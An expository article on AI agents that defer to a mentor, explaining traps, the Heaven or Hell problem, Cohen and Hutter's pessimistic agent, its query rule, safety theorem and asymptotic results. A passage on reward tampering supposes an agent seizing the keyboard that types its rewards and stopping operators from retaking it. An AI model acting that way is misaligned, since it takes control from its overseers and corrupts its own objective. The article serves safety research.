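# What it costs an AI agent to defer to a mentor: how often it must ask and how far it can outperform the mentor

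## Why a cautious agent needs a mentor, and what that can cost

An AI agent that must learn where some mistakes are permanent can be designed to defer to a mentor. The agent acts on its own most of the time, but when it is unsure, it hands the choice to the mentor, who may be a person or a program that people already trust. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, credits the name "ask for help" to work by Clouse in 1997. The safety benefit is fairly easy to see, but the loss in capability is harder to determine because deference can limit an agent in more than one way.

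### An agent that learns by acting

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies agents of this kind. At each time step, the agent picks an action, and its surroundings (the environment) return an observation and a reward, a number usually between 0 and 1 that scores how well things are going. A policy is a rule for choosing the next action based on everything that has happened so far. The value of a policy is the reward it is expected to bring from now on, usually with later rewards counting for less. The agent tries to find a policy with high value, without knowing at first how the environment will respond to its actions.

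Many of the agents in this literature deal with that ignorance by assigning weights to a set of hypotheses about the environment, called world-models. Each world-model gives the probability of every observation and reward after any history and action. The agent starts with a prior weight for each world-model. As data arrive, it multiplies each weight by the probability that world-model gave to what happened, then rescales the weights to sum to one. This procedure is Bayes' rule, and the updated weights are the posterior. Suppose an agent holds two world-models with prior weights of 0.5 each. The first gives a 90% chance of a reward after some action, and the second gives 30%. If the agent takes that action and the reward arrives, the weights become 0.75 and 0.25.

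Bayes' rule only redistributes belief among the hypotheses the agent began with, so a world-model with a prior weight of zero stays at zero whatever happens. Proofs about such agents therefore usually assume realizability, meaning that the truth is one of the agent's hypotheses. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that acts on a worst-case estimate and may ask a mentor when that estimate looks poor. The paper makes the realizability assumption nearly harmless by allowing a set of hypotheses so large that it includes roughly every environment a computer program could generate. With a set that large, there is no guarantee that a real computer could carry out the updating.

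### Traps and the Heaven or Hell problem

Agents usually learn about an environment by trying things. This works well in video games. Saunders and colleagues note in *Trial without Error* (2017) that researchers who train agents on Atari games do not care if an agent dies millions of times while learning to master one. Leike observes in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) that an agent that loses a game gets to play again, so it has no strong reason to be careful. A robot that drives off a cliff, however, may be too badly damaged to learn anything from the fall.

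The bottom of the cliff is a trap, a situation from which lost reward can never be recovered. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, boil the difficulty down to what they call the "Heaven or Hell" problem. An agent has two actions, neither of which it has tried. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Nothing the agent has seen tells it which is which. (Hutter gave an early version of the argument in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*.)

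No learning method can guarantee a good outcome here. Suppose Heaven gives a reward of 1 per step and Hell gives 0, and the agent lives for T steps, the first of which it spends choosing. In one environment, Action 1 leads to Heaven and Action 2 to Hell. In a second environment, the two are swapped. The agent has no evidence yet, so it must choose Action 1 with the same probability p in both. In the first environment it goes to Hell with probability 1 − p and loses (1 − p)(T − 1) on average. In the second it loses p(T − 1) on average. These losses add up to T − 1, so at least one of them is (T − 1)/2 or more. Over 1,000 steps, any method therefore loses an average of at least about 500 in one of the two environments, which is what the agent would lose by flipping a coin.

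That loss is the agent's regret, the reward it loses relative to a stated comparison policy, in this case the best possible one. Researchers usually hope for sublinear regret, which grows more slowly than the number of steps, so that the average loss per step goes to zero. If the agent falls into a trap, its regret grows in proportion to its lifetime. It cannot escape, so nothing it learns afterwards helps.

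Bayes' rule does not help the agent choose either. If the two mirror-image world-models start with equal weight, they still have equal weight when the agent must choose. An unequal prior would break the tie, but it helps only if it favors the true model, and then the designer has in effect told the agent the answer. Caution is not enough, because Hell is the worst possible outcome of both Action 1 and Action 2, so an agent that ranks actions by their worst case ranks them equally.

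Real environments are rarely so blank. The argument concerns guarantees across all environments, and an agent with good background knowledge may do fine in most of the ones it meets. But milder forms of the problem are common. An agent that has found a decent way of doing things still cannot tell whether an untried action would be far better or ruinous. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, recall that one of them wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tested it, but it bothered him that he might be missing something enormous.

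Most reinforcement learning theory assumes that there are no traps. Some work supposes that the agent goes back to the start every so often, and some that it can always get from any state to any other. Another approach is to count the agent as successful if it does as well as it can from its current state. Plaut and colleagues note that an agent that has landed in Hell would then count as successful, since every action there is equally bad and so any choice is optimal. Training in a simulator helps up to a point, but Kosoy has in mind jobs such as surgery, rescue work or flying a spacecraft, where the simulation may leave out details that matter.

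### What a mentor changes

A mentor can break the tie if the agent makes a query on the first step, which means asking the mentor to choose or show the action. If the mentor knows that Action 1 leads to Heaven, the agent gets there without trying Action 2. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) points out that in everyday life, nobody has to learn purely by trial and error, because people can also ask for help.

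A mentor gives the agent prior knowledge. Kosoy argues that the agent needs some such knowledge once traps exist, and that this requirement is less demanding than it sounds, since people already have the knowledge for any task they can do. But it is hard to get that knowledge into a machine. Much of what a surgeon knows, for example, is intuitive and difficult to specify formally, but a surgeon standing by can supply it one decision at a time.

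A second reason to give a cautious agent a mentor is that the mentor explores in its place. Pessimism discourages exploration, as Cohen and Hutter say of their own agent, and an agent that avoids whatever it has not tried may never discover a better option.

Above all, the mentor must be safe, because an agent that copies a mentor into Hell ends up there too. But the mentor need not be especially skilled or able to spot danger in general. In the design proposed in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026), it only has to know one safe thing to do. This is less demanding than having a human watch the agent and block bad actions. Cohen and colleagues would prefer the watching arrangement wherever the human can reliably recognise danger, because it interferes less, but they doubt that humans often can in complex environments. A person may avoid a dangerous sequence of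 actions simply because it is long and strange, yet fail to recognise it when a machine begins to carry it out.

An agent can also be careful by doing nothing. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that has no mentor but can abstain for a reward of zero. This approach works only if doing nothing is safe, as it is for a program that recommends loans but not for a surgeon in the middle of an operation.

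### Three costs

An AI agent that defers to a mentor takes up the mentor's time, forgoes reward by staying close to what the mentor does, and falls behind agents under no such limit. A trainee surgeon who can call a consultant into the operating theatre at any moment faces the same three problems. Every call takes the consultant away from other patients. The trainee also learns to do things the consultant's way, even for the occasional patient who would have done better with a different technique. Meanwhile, another hospital lets its trainees try whatever they like. Some injure people, but others pick up new methods quickly, and their hospital treats more patients.

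The mentor's time is the easiest to measure, because one can count queries, and it raises the most immediate practical worry. Liaw and Plaut point out that as more AI systems are deployed, it may be impractical to give each one a human supervisor. Theorists mostly ask that an agent become self-sufficient in the sense that its query count is sublinear, meaning that it grows more slowly than time. Such an agent asks less and less often but may never stop asking. If its query count grew as the square root of time, for example, it would make 1,000 queries in the first million steps and 10,000 in the first hundred million.

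Forgone reward is what the agent could have earned by departing from what the mentor does. Kosoy gives the example of a row of slot machines, all harmless but some paying better than others, and a mentor who pulls levers at random. The mentor is perfectly safe, but an agent that always defers to it will earn the average payout forever, when a few careful trials would have shown which machine was best. Here, asking too much loses the agent reward as well as taking up the mentor's time.

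Lost ground differs from forgone reward in that it compares the agent with a rival that explores freely. How well that rival does depends on its surroundings. Among harmless slot machines, it loses almost nothing by being reckless, but where traps are common, it may not survive. Cohen and colleagues argue that in sufficiently dangerous environments, an agent that explores enough to be sure of eventually acting optimally will end up either destroyed or so incapacitated that it could no longer destroy itself if it tried. The amount of lost ground therefore depends on how many traps there are and how soon a free explorer hits one, which theory about the agent alone can't determine.

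Plaut and colleagues considered combining queries and regret into one figure, but kept them separate because it was unclear how much regret one query should count for. An hour of a surgeon's time and a slightly worse operation, for example, have no common unit.

### A guarantee is not a ceiling

The typical promise about an agent with a mentor is that it will do at least as well as the mentor in the long run. Cohen and Hutter say that the mentor in their work "lower-bounds the capability of the agent", and that it could be "some known-safe policy we would like to improve". Such a floor does not imply that the agent cannot do much better than its mentor, nor would such a ceiling imply the floor. An agent that always defers trivially meets the floor but, as Cohen and colleagues observe, has no chance of exceeding it. An agent that defers only sometimes can have the same floor and still outperform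 its mentor.

Cohen and colleagues built an agent that outperformed its mentor in a simulated 10-by-10 grid. Some squares gave rewards, and others were traps that imposed a penalty of 30 on every step thereafter. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, the agent collected more reward than the mentor while deferring to it on about 7% of steps. It also outperformed three agents designed to explore for themselves, which kept exploring until they fell into traps. The experiment is good evidence that a mentor's performance need not limit the agent's, but because a mentor that moves at random is easy to beat, it is weak evidence about how far an agent could outperform a competent one.

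The strength of the floor also depends on what the agent is compared with. Plaut and colleagues compare it with a mentor that starts from the same initial state, so if the agent falls into a trap, everything it loses there counts against it. Other guarantees, including Cohen and Hutter's, compare it with a mentor that starts from the agent's current state. Matching the mentor is then a much smaller achievement if the agent is already in a trap, because the mentor would start there too. Kosoy uses a stricter standard than either, the best possible policy, and so requires more of the mentor, who must never enter a trap and must have some chance of picking the best action in any state.

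If there is a ceiling on the agent's performance, it comes from the safety side of these designs. Ebtekar and Cohen's agent has a performance floor at the level of its best mentor, but it also avoids being the first to cause certain kinds of unprecedented event, and it cannot tell good novelties from bad ones. They acknowledge that this rules out some harmless actions and may also keep the agent from outcomes that require superhuman performance beyond the mentors' ability. In the surgeon analogy, the trainee might come to perform the standard operation with fewer slips than the consultant but never invent a new operation.

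## How the pessimistic agent decides whether to ask

At every step, Cohen and Hutter's agent works out what it would do on its own, then either does it or lets the mentor choose. It judges its own plans by the worst that could plausibly happen, but it judges the mentor by a possibility drawn at random from its beliefs, so the comparison favors the mentor.

### Choosing a plan by its worst case

The agent starts each step with a posterior weight for every world-model. It adds up the weights, from the most probable model to the least, until the total exceeds β, the pessimism level, which the designers fix in advance between 0 and 1. The models counted by then form the plausible set, and the agent plans using only these. For example, if the weights are 0.6, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.05, an agent with β = 0.8 keeps the top two models and an agent with β = 0.9 keeps the top three. The set always includes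 any model whose weight is at least 1 − β, because the other models' weights cannot add up to more than β.

Next, the agent compares plans. A plan here is a complete policy, covering whatever might happen later as well as the next action. Its value in a given world-model is the expected amount of

(1 − γ) × (r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …)

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards from now on, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The factor 1 − γ keeps values on the same scale as rewards, so a plan that brings a reward of 0.6 at every step has a value of 0.6. The pessimistic value of a plan is the lowest value that any model in the plausible set gives it. The agent picks the plan whose pessimistic value is highest.

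This is how one would play against an opponent who sees the plan and then chooses the world from the plausible set. If the opponent could choose any world, it could nearly always find one in which the plan earns nothing, at least if the set of models is as large as Cohen and Hutter have in mind. Every plan would then look equally bad. Cohen and Hutter note that Gaskett found in 2003 that preparing for this extreme worst case did more harm than good. Their own rule reverses an earlier one by Sunehag and Hutter, whose optimistic agent judges each plan by its best case so that it will explore. Judging by the worst case makes the agent avoid novelty instead.

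### Comparing the plan with the mentor

The agent also has a set of mentor-models, each a policy that the mentor might be following. It assigns each model a weight and updates the weights by Bayes' rule only when it queries the mentor, because it learns nothing about the mentor from its own actions.

To decide whether to ask, the agent draws one world-model and one mentor-model at random, each with a probability equal to its current weight. It calculates the value of following that mentor-model in that world-model. Call this X, and call the pessimistic value of the agent's own best plan Y. The agent then draws a positive random number Z, which might be spread evenly between 0 and 2, and makes a query if

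X > Y + Z.

It also makes a query whenever Y = 0, whatever X and Z are. Cohen and Hutter call this the zero condition.

The agent draws a hypothesis with probability proportional to its weight, which is called Thompson sampling. An unlikely hypothesis about the mentor can therefore still prompt a query occasionally. If the agent instead compared Y with the mentor's average value, a 5% chance that the mentor knew something much better might never make it ask. The agent draws from all the world-models, including those outside the plausible set.

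The noise Z must sometimes be very close to 0, so that even a slight advantage for the mentor can lead to a query. Z must also sometimes be greater than 1, the most by which X can exceed Y, so that the agent always has some chance of acting for itself unless the zero condition holds. Cohen and Hutter add this second requirement to make the proofs easier. If Z is spread evenly between 0 and 2, the probability of a query is at most one half unless the zero condition holds.

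The agent compares X with Y to judge whether the mentor would earn more reward, not whether the situation is dangerous. In a strange situation, the agent will take a safe option without asking if one exists and it has no reason to think the mentor would earn more. The zero condition is the only one that makes the agent ask because it has no safe option. Cohen and Hutter attribute the agent's robustness to its pessimism, not to the mentor's supervision.

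### A worked example

Suppose the agent has two world-models and must choose between a familiar action and a new one. Model 1 has weight 0.9 and model 2 has weight 0.1. The familiar action is worth 0.6 in both models. The new action is worth 0.9 in model 1, but it is a trap worth 0 in model 2. The agent also has two mentor-models with equal weight. The mentor takes the familiar action in one and the new action in the other.

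With β = 0.95, model 1 alone does not cover enough of the agent's belief, so the plausible set contains both models. The pessimistic value is 0.6 for the familiar action and 0 for the new one, so the agent's own plan is to take the familiar action, and Y = 0.6. Whether it asks depends on which of four pairs it draws.

| World-model drawn | Mentor's action in the mentor-model drawn | Chance of this draw | X | Chance of asking after this draw |
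|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | New | 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.15 |
| Model 1 | Familiar | 0.45 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Model 2 | New | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Model 2 | Familiar | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0 |

Only the top row can lead to a query. There, X exceeds Y by 0.3, so the agent asks when Z is below 0.3. If Z is spread evenly between 0 and 2, this happens 15% of the time, so the query probability is 0.45 × 0.15 = 0.0675. If the agent faces the same choice at every step, it will first ask after about 15 steps on average.

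What the agent learns from asking depends on what the mentor does. If the mentor takes the familiar action, the agent rules out the mentor-model in which the mentor takes the new one. If the mentor takes the new action and a reward arrives, the agent rules out model 2 and takes the new action itself from then on. In both cases, the agent has no reason to ask again after this one query. Cohen and Hutter prove that the query probability also falls to zero in much more complicated cases.

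Now suppose β = 0.85. Model 1 alone covers more than 85% of the agent's belief, so model 2 drops out of the plausible set. The new action now has a pessimistic value of 0.9. The agent takes it, and it never asks because no mentor could do better than 0.9 in either model. By its own estimate, the agent has a 10% chance of falling into a trap.

At any point in the agent's life, a higher β can only add models to the plausible set, and extra models can only lower Y. So the query probability stays the same or goes up.

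### When every action might be worth nothing

Adding a third model can trigger the zero condition. In model 3, the familiar action is worth 0 and the new action is worth 0.9. If models 1, 2 and 3 have weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and β is set back to 0.95, all three models are in the plausible set. The new action is worth 0 in model 2, and the familiar action is worth 0 in model 3, so Y = 0 and the agent is certain to ask. Each model contains an action worth at least 0.6, but the agent does not know which action that is.

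Without the zero condition, the agent would decide whether to ask by comparing X with Y + Z, and in this example it would ask only about a third of the time. On the other steps it would choose between two actions with the same pessimistic value, so its pessimism would not help it avoid the trap.

The Heaven or Hell problem has the same structure, with two equally weighted world-models. If β is 0.5 or more, the plausible set contains both models, so every action has a pessimistic value of 0 and the agent asks the mentor on its first step. If β is below 0.5, the set contains only one model, and the agent acts without asking, going through whichever door is best under that model.

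An agent that kept meeting the zero condition would never act on its own. To prevent this, Cohen and Hutter assume that the true rewards always exceed some small positive number. The agent then believes a reward of exactly zero is possible but never receives one. As its plausible models become more accurate, they eventually all give some plan a positive value, and the zero condition stops applying after a finite number of steps. In an online post introducing the agent, Cohen points out that if somebody gave it a reward of zero by mistake, the performance guarantees would fail but the safety guarantees would still hold.

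### Why designers want a high β

An ordinary Bayesian agent would average over its models instead of using the worst one. In the two-model example, it would value the new action at 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.81, which is more than 0.6, so it would take the new action despite the trap. The pessimistic agent with β = 0.85 also takes the new action, but it does so because its plausible set leaves out the model with the trap. Pessimism protects the agent only from dangers in the plausible set, so β has to be high enough to include them.

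*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) compares the choice to that of a committee of wise people whose theories fit the evidence equally well, where one theory is right but nobody knows which. If the committee votes on whether an action is harmful, the person with the right theory could be outvoted, but the committee cannot underestimate the danger if it goes by whoever predicts the most harm. Real theories are not all equally plausible, so the paper also takes account of how probable each one is, much as β does.

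Cohen and Hutter were especially worried about an agent that tampers with its own rewards. Suppose an agent's operators type its rewards into a computer. Everything the agent has seen might fit both a world-model in which reward depends on how satisfied the operators are and one in which it depends on which keys somebody presses. If the keyboard model is right, the best plan may be to seize the keyboard and stop anyone from taking it back. An ordinary Bayesian agent might try this to find out which model is correct. A pessimistic agent with both models in its plausible set would value seizing the keyboard at no more than its value under the satisfaction model, which is presumably very low.

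Cohen and Hutter present this only as an informal argument. It depends on the satisfaction model having enough weight to be included in the plausible set, which could well be true for such a simple idea but is not guaranteed. Cohen suspects that β could be much lower here than the formal safety theorem requires.

The difference between averaging and pessimism also matters for imitation. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024), Cohen, Hutter, Bengio and Russell consider a system that seeks reward while staying close to a model of what a trusted person would do. If that model is a Bayesian average, the system can exploit outlandish possibilities that the average has not fully ruled out. They sum up the resulting rule as "Don't do anything [that you know] I would never do". With a pessimistic model, the rule becomes "Don't do anything I might never do", which is much harder to get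 around.

The main argument against a high β is that it may limit the agent's performance. Cohen admits it is unclear how useful the agent would be if it were pessimistic enough for people to be confident that it was safe.

### The theorem on unprecedented events

Cohen and Hutter's main safety result concerns events that have never happened in the agent's history. They define an event as a set of histories that each end in an action, and the event happens when an action completes one of them. A simple example is "The agent has just pressed the red button." Cohen's example is "Everyone is probably about to be dead."

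The theorem covers any event E that a program could recognise within limits on time and memory. The designers set those limits when they choose the set of world-models. They only need an upper bound on the computation needed to recognise the event, and do not have to write the program or even know how to define the event.

For such an event, the theorem states that the following holds for the agent's whole life, with a probability of at least

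1 − (1 − β) / (c_E w(μ)).

If the event E has not happened yet, it will not happen at the next step unless the mentor chooses the action. Here μ is the true world-model, w(μ) is its prior weight, and c_E is a positive constant that depends on E.

The proof uses a modified copy of the true world-model. The copy matches the true model exactly until E happens, after which the reward is zero forever. The agent's set of models contains this copy, because a program that can simulate the true environment can also check for E at each step without exceeding the limits. The constant c_E is the copy's prior weight divided by the true model's.

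Until E happens, the truth and the copy assign the same probability to everything the agent sees. Bayes' rule therefore multiplies both weights by the same amount, and their ratio stays at c_E. Until then, no amount of experience can rule out the copy without also ruling out the truth.

Now suppose the copy's weight is greater than 1 − β, so the copy is in the plausible set. Any plan whose next action causes E then has a pessimistic value of zero. If the agent has another plan with a positive pessimistic value, it prefers that one. If it has none, the zero condition holds and the agent asks the mentor. The agent does not cause E itself in either case.

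This protection can fail only if the copy drops out of the plausible set, which requires the truth's weight to fall very low. Misleading data can make a false model look better than the true one for a while, but the truth's weight is unlikely to fall far. Its reciprocal neither rises nor falls on average, like a gambler's money in a fair game, so the chance that the reciprocal ever grows to c times its starting value is at most 1 in c. For example, if the truth starts with a weight of 0.1, the chance that it ever falls to 0.001 is at most 1%. Cohen and Hutter get their bound by applying this limit to the weight at which the copy could drop out.

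If the truth's weight never falls too far for an event with a given c_E, it also never falls too far for any event whose constant is at least as large. The agent will therefore avoid being the first to cause any of these events, including harmless and beneficial ones. It also has no incentive to work towards them, because every plan has a pessimistic value of zero after such an event.

The theorem is harder to apply to a slow-acting catastrophe. An agent might take an action today that causes a disaster in ten years, long after its last chance to reconsider. Cohen answers that "taking an action that will eventually cause E with at least a certain probability" is itself an event, which happens as soon as the agent acts. The theorem can apply to that event too, but recognising it requires predicting the future, which may take more computation than the designers allowed for.

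### How high β has to be

The bound is useful only if 1 − β is much smaller than c_E × w(μ). Cohen and Hutter give no typical value for c_E, but a common kind of prior gives a rough idea. It halves a model's weight for every extra bit in the program that describes it. The copy's program has to include everything in the true model plus a test for E. If we assume, for illustration, that the test takes 20 bits, c_E is about 2⁻²⁰, or roughly one in a million.

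Suppose also that w(μ) = 0.1 and that the designers will accept a 1% chance of failure. Then

1 − β = 0.01 × 2⁻²⁰ × 0.1 ≈ 10⁻⁹,

so β must be about 0.999999999. The agent has to plan for possibilities that it considers a billion to one against. With β = 0.95, as in the worked example, the bound comes out at about −524,000, which is no guarantee at all. The agent might still behave safely, since the bound only limits how often it can fail, but the theorem would give no reason to expect so.

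Twenty bits is also very little, less than a computer normally uses to store three letters. Each further bit halves the largest 1 − β the designers can use. If the test for E took 100 bits, 1 − β would have to be about 10⁻³³. A description of everyone being about to die would almost certainly take more than 100 bits, at least for an agent that had to build it from scratch.

Cohen and Hutter suggest easing the requirement by having the mentor choose all the actions for an initial period. The agent could then treat its posterior at the end as a new prior, in which the true model's weight might be quite large. This addresses a small w(μ) well but does little about c_E. If E never happens during the initial period, the ratio between the copy's weight and the truth's does not change. Even if the truth's weight rose from 0.1 almost to 1, the required 1 − β in the 20-bit example would only rise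 from about 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸.

The designers also have to guess these quantities, since they do not know the true model. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda face a similar difficulty in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021), where an agent that imitates its mentor takes a minimum over probable mentor-models. They recommend that designers estimate the weight of the true mentor-model and set the cut-off a few orders of magnitude below it.

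### Approximations and a simpler rule

Cohen and Hutter give an algorithm that approximates their agent by looking only a limited number of steps ahead, but it still has to consider every possible sequence of events within those steps. With γ = 0.99 and a permitted error of 0.01, it must look 459 steps ahead. Even with only two actions and two possible rewards at each step, the agent would have to evaluate more than 10²⁷⁶ futures. Cohen has suggested approximating the worst case with an adversary that would search for a simple world-model that fits the past but in which the agent's plan does badly.

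The later design by Ebtekar and Cohen uses neither the plausible set nor the comparison against a sampled mentor. Their agent takes an ordinary Bayesian average over its models, but those models allow for a huge loss, −L, even though the true rewards lie between 0 and 1. The agent hands control to a mentor whenever the predicted value of its best plan is −1 or lower, and also at random times to learn from what the mentor does.

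In the two-model example, suppose the trap in model 2 is worth −L instead of 0. The average value of the new action becomes 0.81 − 0.1L. If L is greater than 2.1, this is below 0.6 and the agent sticks to the familiar action, as the pessimistic agent does with β = 0.95. When model 3 is added and its trap is also worth −L, the best available plan is worth 0.81 − 0.1L, so the agent calls the mentor once L reaches 18.1.

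The simpler rule also has a stronger guarantee. If L is large enough, the agent is certain, not just very likely, never to cause a given event before a mentor does, and the required L does not depend on the weight of the true world-model. But L must be at least a fixed constant times 2 to the power of the number of bits in the shortest program that recognises the event. Complicated events therefore require the same kind of extreme caution as with the original agent, with a huge L in place of a tiny 1 − β.

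## Why the probability of asking falls to zero

Cohen and Hutter's agent queries the mentor when it draws a world-model and a mentor-model that together predict more reward from following the mentor than from following its own plan. In the long run, it stops drawing such pairs. Cohen and Hutter prove that the query probability θ goes to zero and that the agent's own plan ends up worth at least as much as the mentor's policy. Both results hold "with probability 1", which means that exceptions are conceivable, just as a fair coin could land heads forever, but their total probability is zero.

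### What the agent learns about its own behavior

The proof starts from a result that Cohen and Hutter call the "merging of top opinions" (Lemma 3). In the long run, every world-model in the plausible set agrees with the truth about what the agent's behavior will lead to. More precisely, the total variation distance between each model and the truth goes to zero, even for the worst model in the set. This distance is the largest difference between the probability a model gives an event and the event's true probability, across all events in the agent's future, near or distant.

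Hutter showed in 2009 that if the true model is among those considered, either a model's predictions converge to those of the true model or its weight goes to zero. A model that keeps predicting badly keeps losing weight relative to the true model, whose weight never goes to zero.

The lemma would follow immediately if the agent had only finitely many models. With infinitely many, one false model might hold a large weight for a while, then lose it to another that the data had not yet contradicted, and so on forever. The plausible set would then always contain a bad model. Cohen and Hutter rule this out by proving that the limits of all the weights add up to 1, a result they could not find in the literature.

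Suppose the truth starts with a weight of 0.1 and a large group of unlikely models starts with a combined weight of 0.0001. The group can hold a tenth of the agent's belief only if it assigns the data at least 100 times the probability that the truth does. The chance of this happening infinitely often is at most 1%, and it is lower for a group with less starting weight. So the plausible set eventually draws only on a fixed, finite list of models, all of which merge with the truth.

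The lemma covers only what the agent actually does, including its queries. Two models can make the same predictions about all of that and still differ forever in what they predict for a red button that neither the agent nor the mentor presses. The agent may therefore keep avoiding the button long after it has almost stopped asking.

### Why asking cannot keep looking worthwhile

Theorem 5 concerns pairs of one world-model and one mentor-model whose combined weight (the product of the two weights) always stays above some fixed positive number. For any such pair and any positive margin, however small, the pair's estimate of the value of following the mentor exceeds the true value of the agent's own plan by more than that margin at only finitely many steps.

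Cohen and Hutter prove this by contradiction. Suppose a pair's combined weight never falls below 0.02, and the pair keeps predicting that the mentor will do 0.07 better than the agent's plan. By Lemma 3, the plausible models' estimates of the value of the agent's plan eventually come within 0.01 of the truth. This part of the proof requires the random noise Z to exceed 1 sometimes, so that the agent follows its own plan often enough to learn its value. Whenever the agent then draws the pair at one of these steps, the mentor's predicted advantage is at least 0.06. If Z is spread evenly between 0 and 2, it is smaller than this advantage 3% of the time, so the query probability is at least 0.02 × 0.03 = 0.0006. Because this lower bound doesn't shrink, the agent asks infinitely often over infinitely many such steps.

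Suppose first that the mentor's advantage comes from a single action. When the agent asks, it sees what the mentor does and what happens next. If the mentor-model or the world-model is wrong about this, it loses its weight, which contradicts the assumption that it keeps it. If both are right, every plausible model eventually predicts a higher reward for the mentor's action. But the agent always chooses the plan with the highest pessimistic value, so its plan would already include that action, and the mentor would have no advantage.

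An advantage may also take many steps to appear. A surgical technique might show its benefit only after an hour's work, so a single query in the middle would reveal little. Cohen and Hutter handle this by induction on the number of steps. If the pair still assigns the mentor a higher value after one query, the agent has some chance of asking again at the next step. Over an endless life, it would make runs of 2, 20 or 200 queries infinitely often. It would therefore learn the results of following the mentor for any fixed number of steps, and the argument for a single action would then apply to the whole run. Any extra reward would have to come after the run, however long it was. But later rewards count for less. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, rewards more than 349 steps away contribute less than 0.03 to the value. Even after the proof allows for estimation errors, this is too little to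 sustain an advantage of 0.07.

### From the theorem to the two main results

To compare the agent with its real mentor, Cohen and Hutter apply Theorem 5 to the true world-model and the true mentor-model. Both start with positive weight by realizability, and neither weight goes to zero. So for any positive margin, however small, the value of the agent's plan is eventually no more than that margin below the mentor's (Corollary 6).

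The query probability goes to zero for a similar reason (Corollary 7). The limits of the weights add up to 1, so some finite list of pairs eventually holds, say, 99.9% of the agent's belief permanently. For each pair on the list, any advantage it predicts for the mentor shrinks to zero, and so does the chance that Z is smaller than that advantage. If the advantage is 0.001, for example, the agent asks only 0.05% of the time when it draws that pair. Pairs outside the list add at most 0.1% to the query probability, and a longer list can make that contribution arbitrarily small, so θ must go to zero. If Z were always zero, the agent could keep asking even when the predicted advantage was only one part in a billion.

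The agent may still have much to learn when it stops asking. Suppose the mentor never takes the best action. After enough queries, the agent gives negligible weight to models in which the mentor takes it. The agent then has no reason to ask, even though it has never found out what the action does.

### Why situations need not repeat

According to Cohen and colleagues, Kosoy's agent learns from a mentor in a simpler way, taking an action in a given state only if it has seen the mentor take that action in the same state. But in a complex environment, the same state rarely occurs twice.

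Cohen and Hutter's agent can learn anyway because each of its hypotheses makes predictions for every situation. Suppose the mentor is a driver, and one mentor-model predicts that the driver slows down in fog while another predicts no change in speed. A query on one foggy road is evidence about what the driver would do on all foggy roads, including those the agent has never seen.

There is also a limit on how much an environment can surprise a Bayesian learner, even if the learner never sees the same thing twice. Ebtekar and Cohen use a standard result of this kind in their proof. If a learner averages over all its world-models, the squared errors of its next-step predictions over its whole life have an expected sum of at most ln(1/w), where w is the prior weight of the true world-model. If w is one in a million, this bound is about 13.8, so the learner's predictions can be off by more than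 0.1 at no more than about 1,380 steps on average.

It also helps that the pessimistic agent's probability of asking depends on what it believes rather than on how many steps have passed. Cohen and colleagues point out that an agent that explores with probability 1/t at step t may miss features of its environment that appear very rarely. If a feature were visible only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, that agent would explore at those steps only about once in total, because 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. The pessimistic agent has at least a 0.0006 chance of asking at each of these steps, however far apart they are, as long as the pair in the earlier example keeps its weight and its prediction.

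These proofs rely on realizability, where proofs for simpler settings rely on repetition. The agent can generalize from one foggy road to another only if one of its hypotheses already does so correctly. Suppose that the mentor takes a detour in fog, but every mentor-model ignores the weather. After many queries on clear days, the agent may be almost certain that the mentor always takes the usual road, and so not ask when it should, in fog. Corollary 6 does not apply here because realizability fails.

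The proof also needs the positive minimum on the true rewards. Without it, the zero condition could make an agent query the mentor at every step forever if it were stuck in a trap where the reward was always zero, even though the mentor could not help.

### How slowly the asking can fade

Cohen and Hutter call their results "merely asymptotic" and would have preferred finite bounds. Corollary 7 implies that θ eventually falls below 1% and stays there, but it puts no limit on how long this takes. The table below shows three illustrative query probabilities that all go to zero. None is an estimate for a real agent.

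| Query probability at step t | Expected queries in the first million steps | Expected queries in the first trillion steps | Does the agent eventually stop asking altogether? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/t² | 1.6 | 1.6 | Yes |
| 1/t | 14 | 28 | No |
| 1/ln t (always asking at the first two steps) | 78,600 | 37.6 billion | No |

An agent that asked with probability 1/t would rarely ask its mentor for help. If the probability were 1/ln t, the agent would still ask about 7% of the time after a million steps, and this rate would take more than 10⁴³ steps to fall below 1%.

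In all three cases, the query count is sublinear, because if the query probability goes to zero, so does its average over time. But a sublinear query count does not imply that the query probability goes to zero. An agent that always asked at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on would make only 1,000 queries in a million steps, but its query probability would keep returning to 1.

Cohen and Hutter's agent therefore counts as self-sufficient. But Corollary 7 applies to each environment separately and gives no bound common to all of them, so designers who do not know the environment cannot use it to work out how much of the mentor's time they will need. Plaut and colleagues give an explicit bound for their own agent that holds for every environment satisfying their assumptions.

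The proof of Theorem 5 shows why a useful rate is hard to extract. It relies on long runs of queries, and late in a run it guarantees the mentor an advantage of only 0.01, which in the earlier example lowers the guaranteed query probability to 0.02 × 0.005 = 0.0001. The chance of 349 queries in a row could be as low as 10⁻¹³⁹⁶. The proof still works because even such an unlikely run will happen in an infinite life, but the probability is too small to be useful for planning. The agent may well learn much faster in practice.

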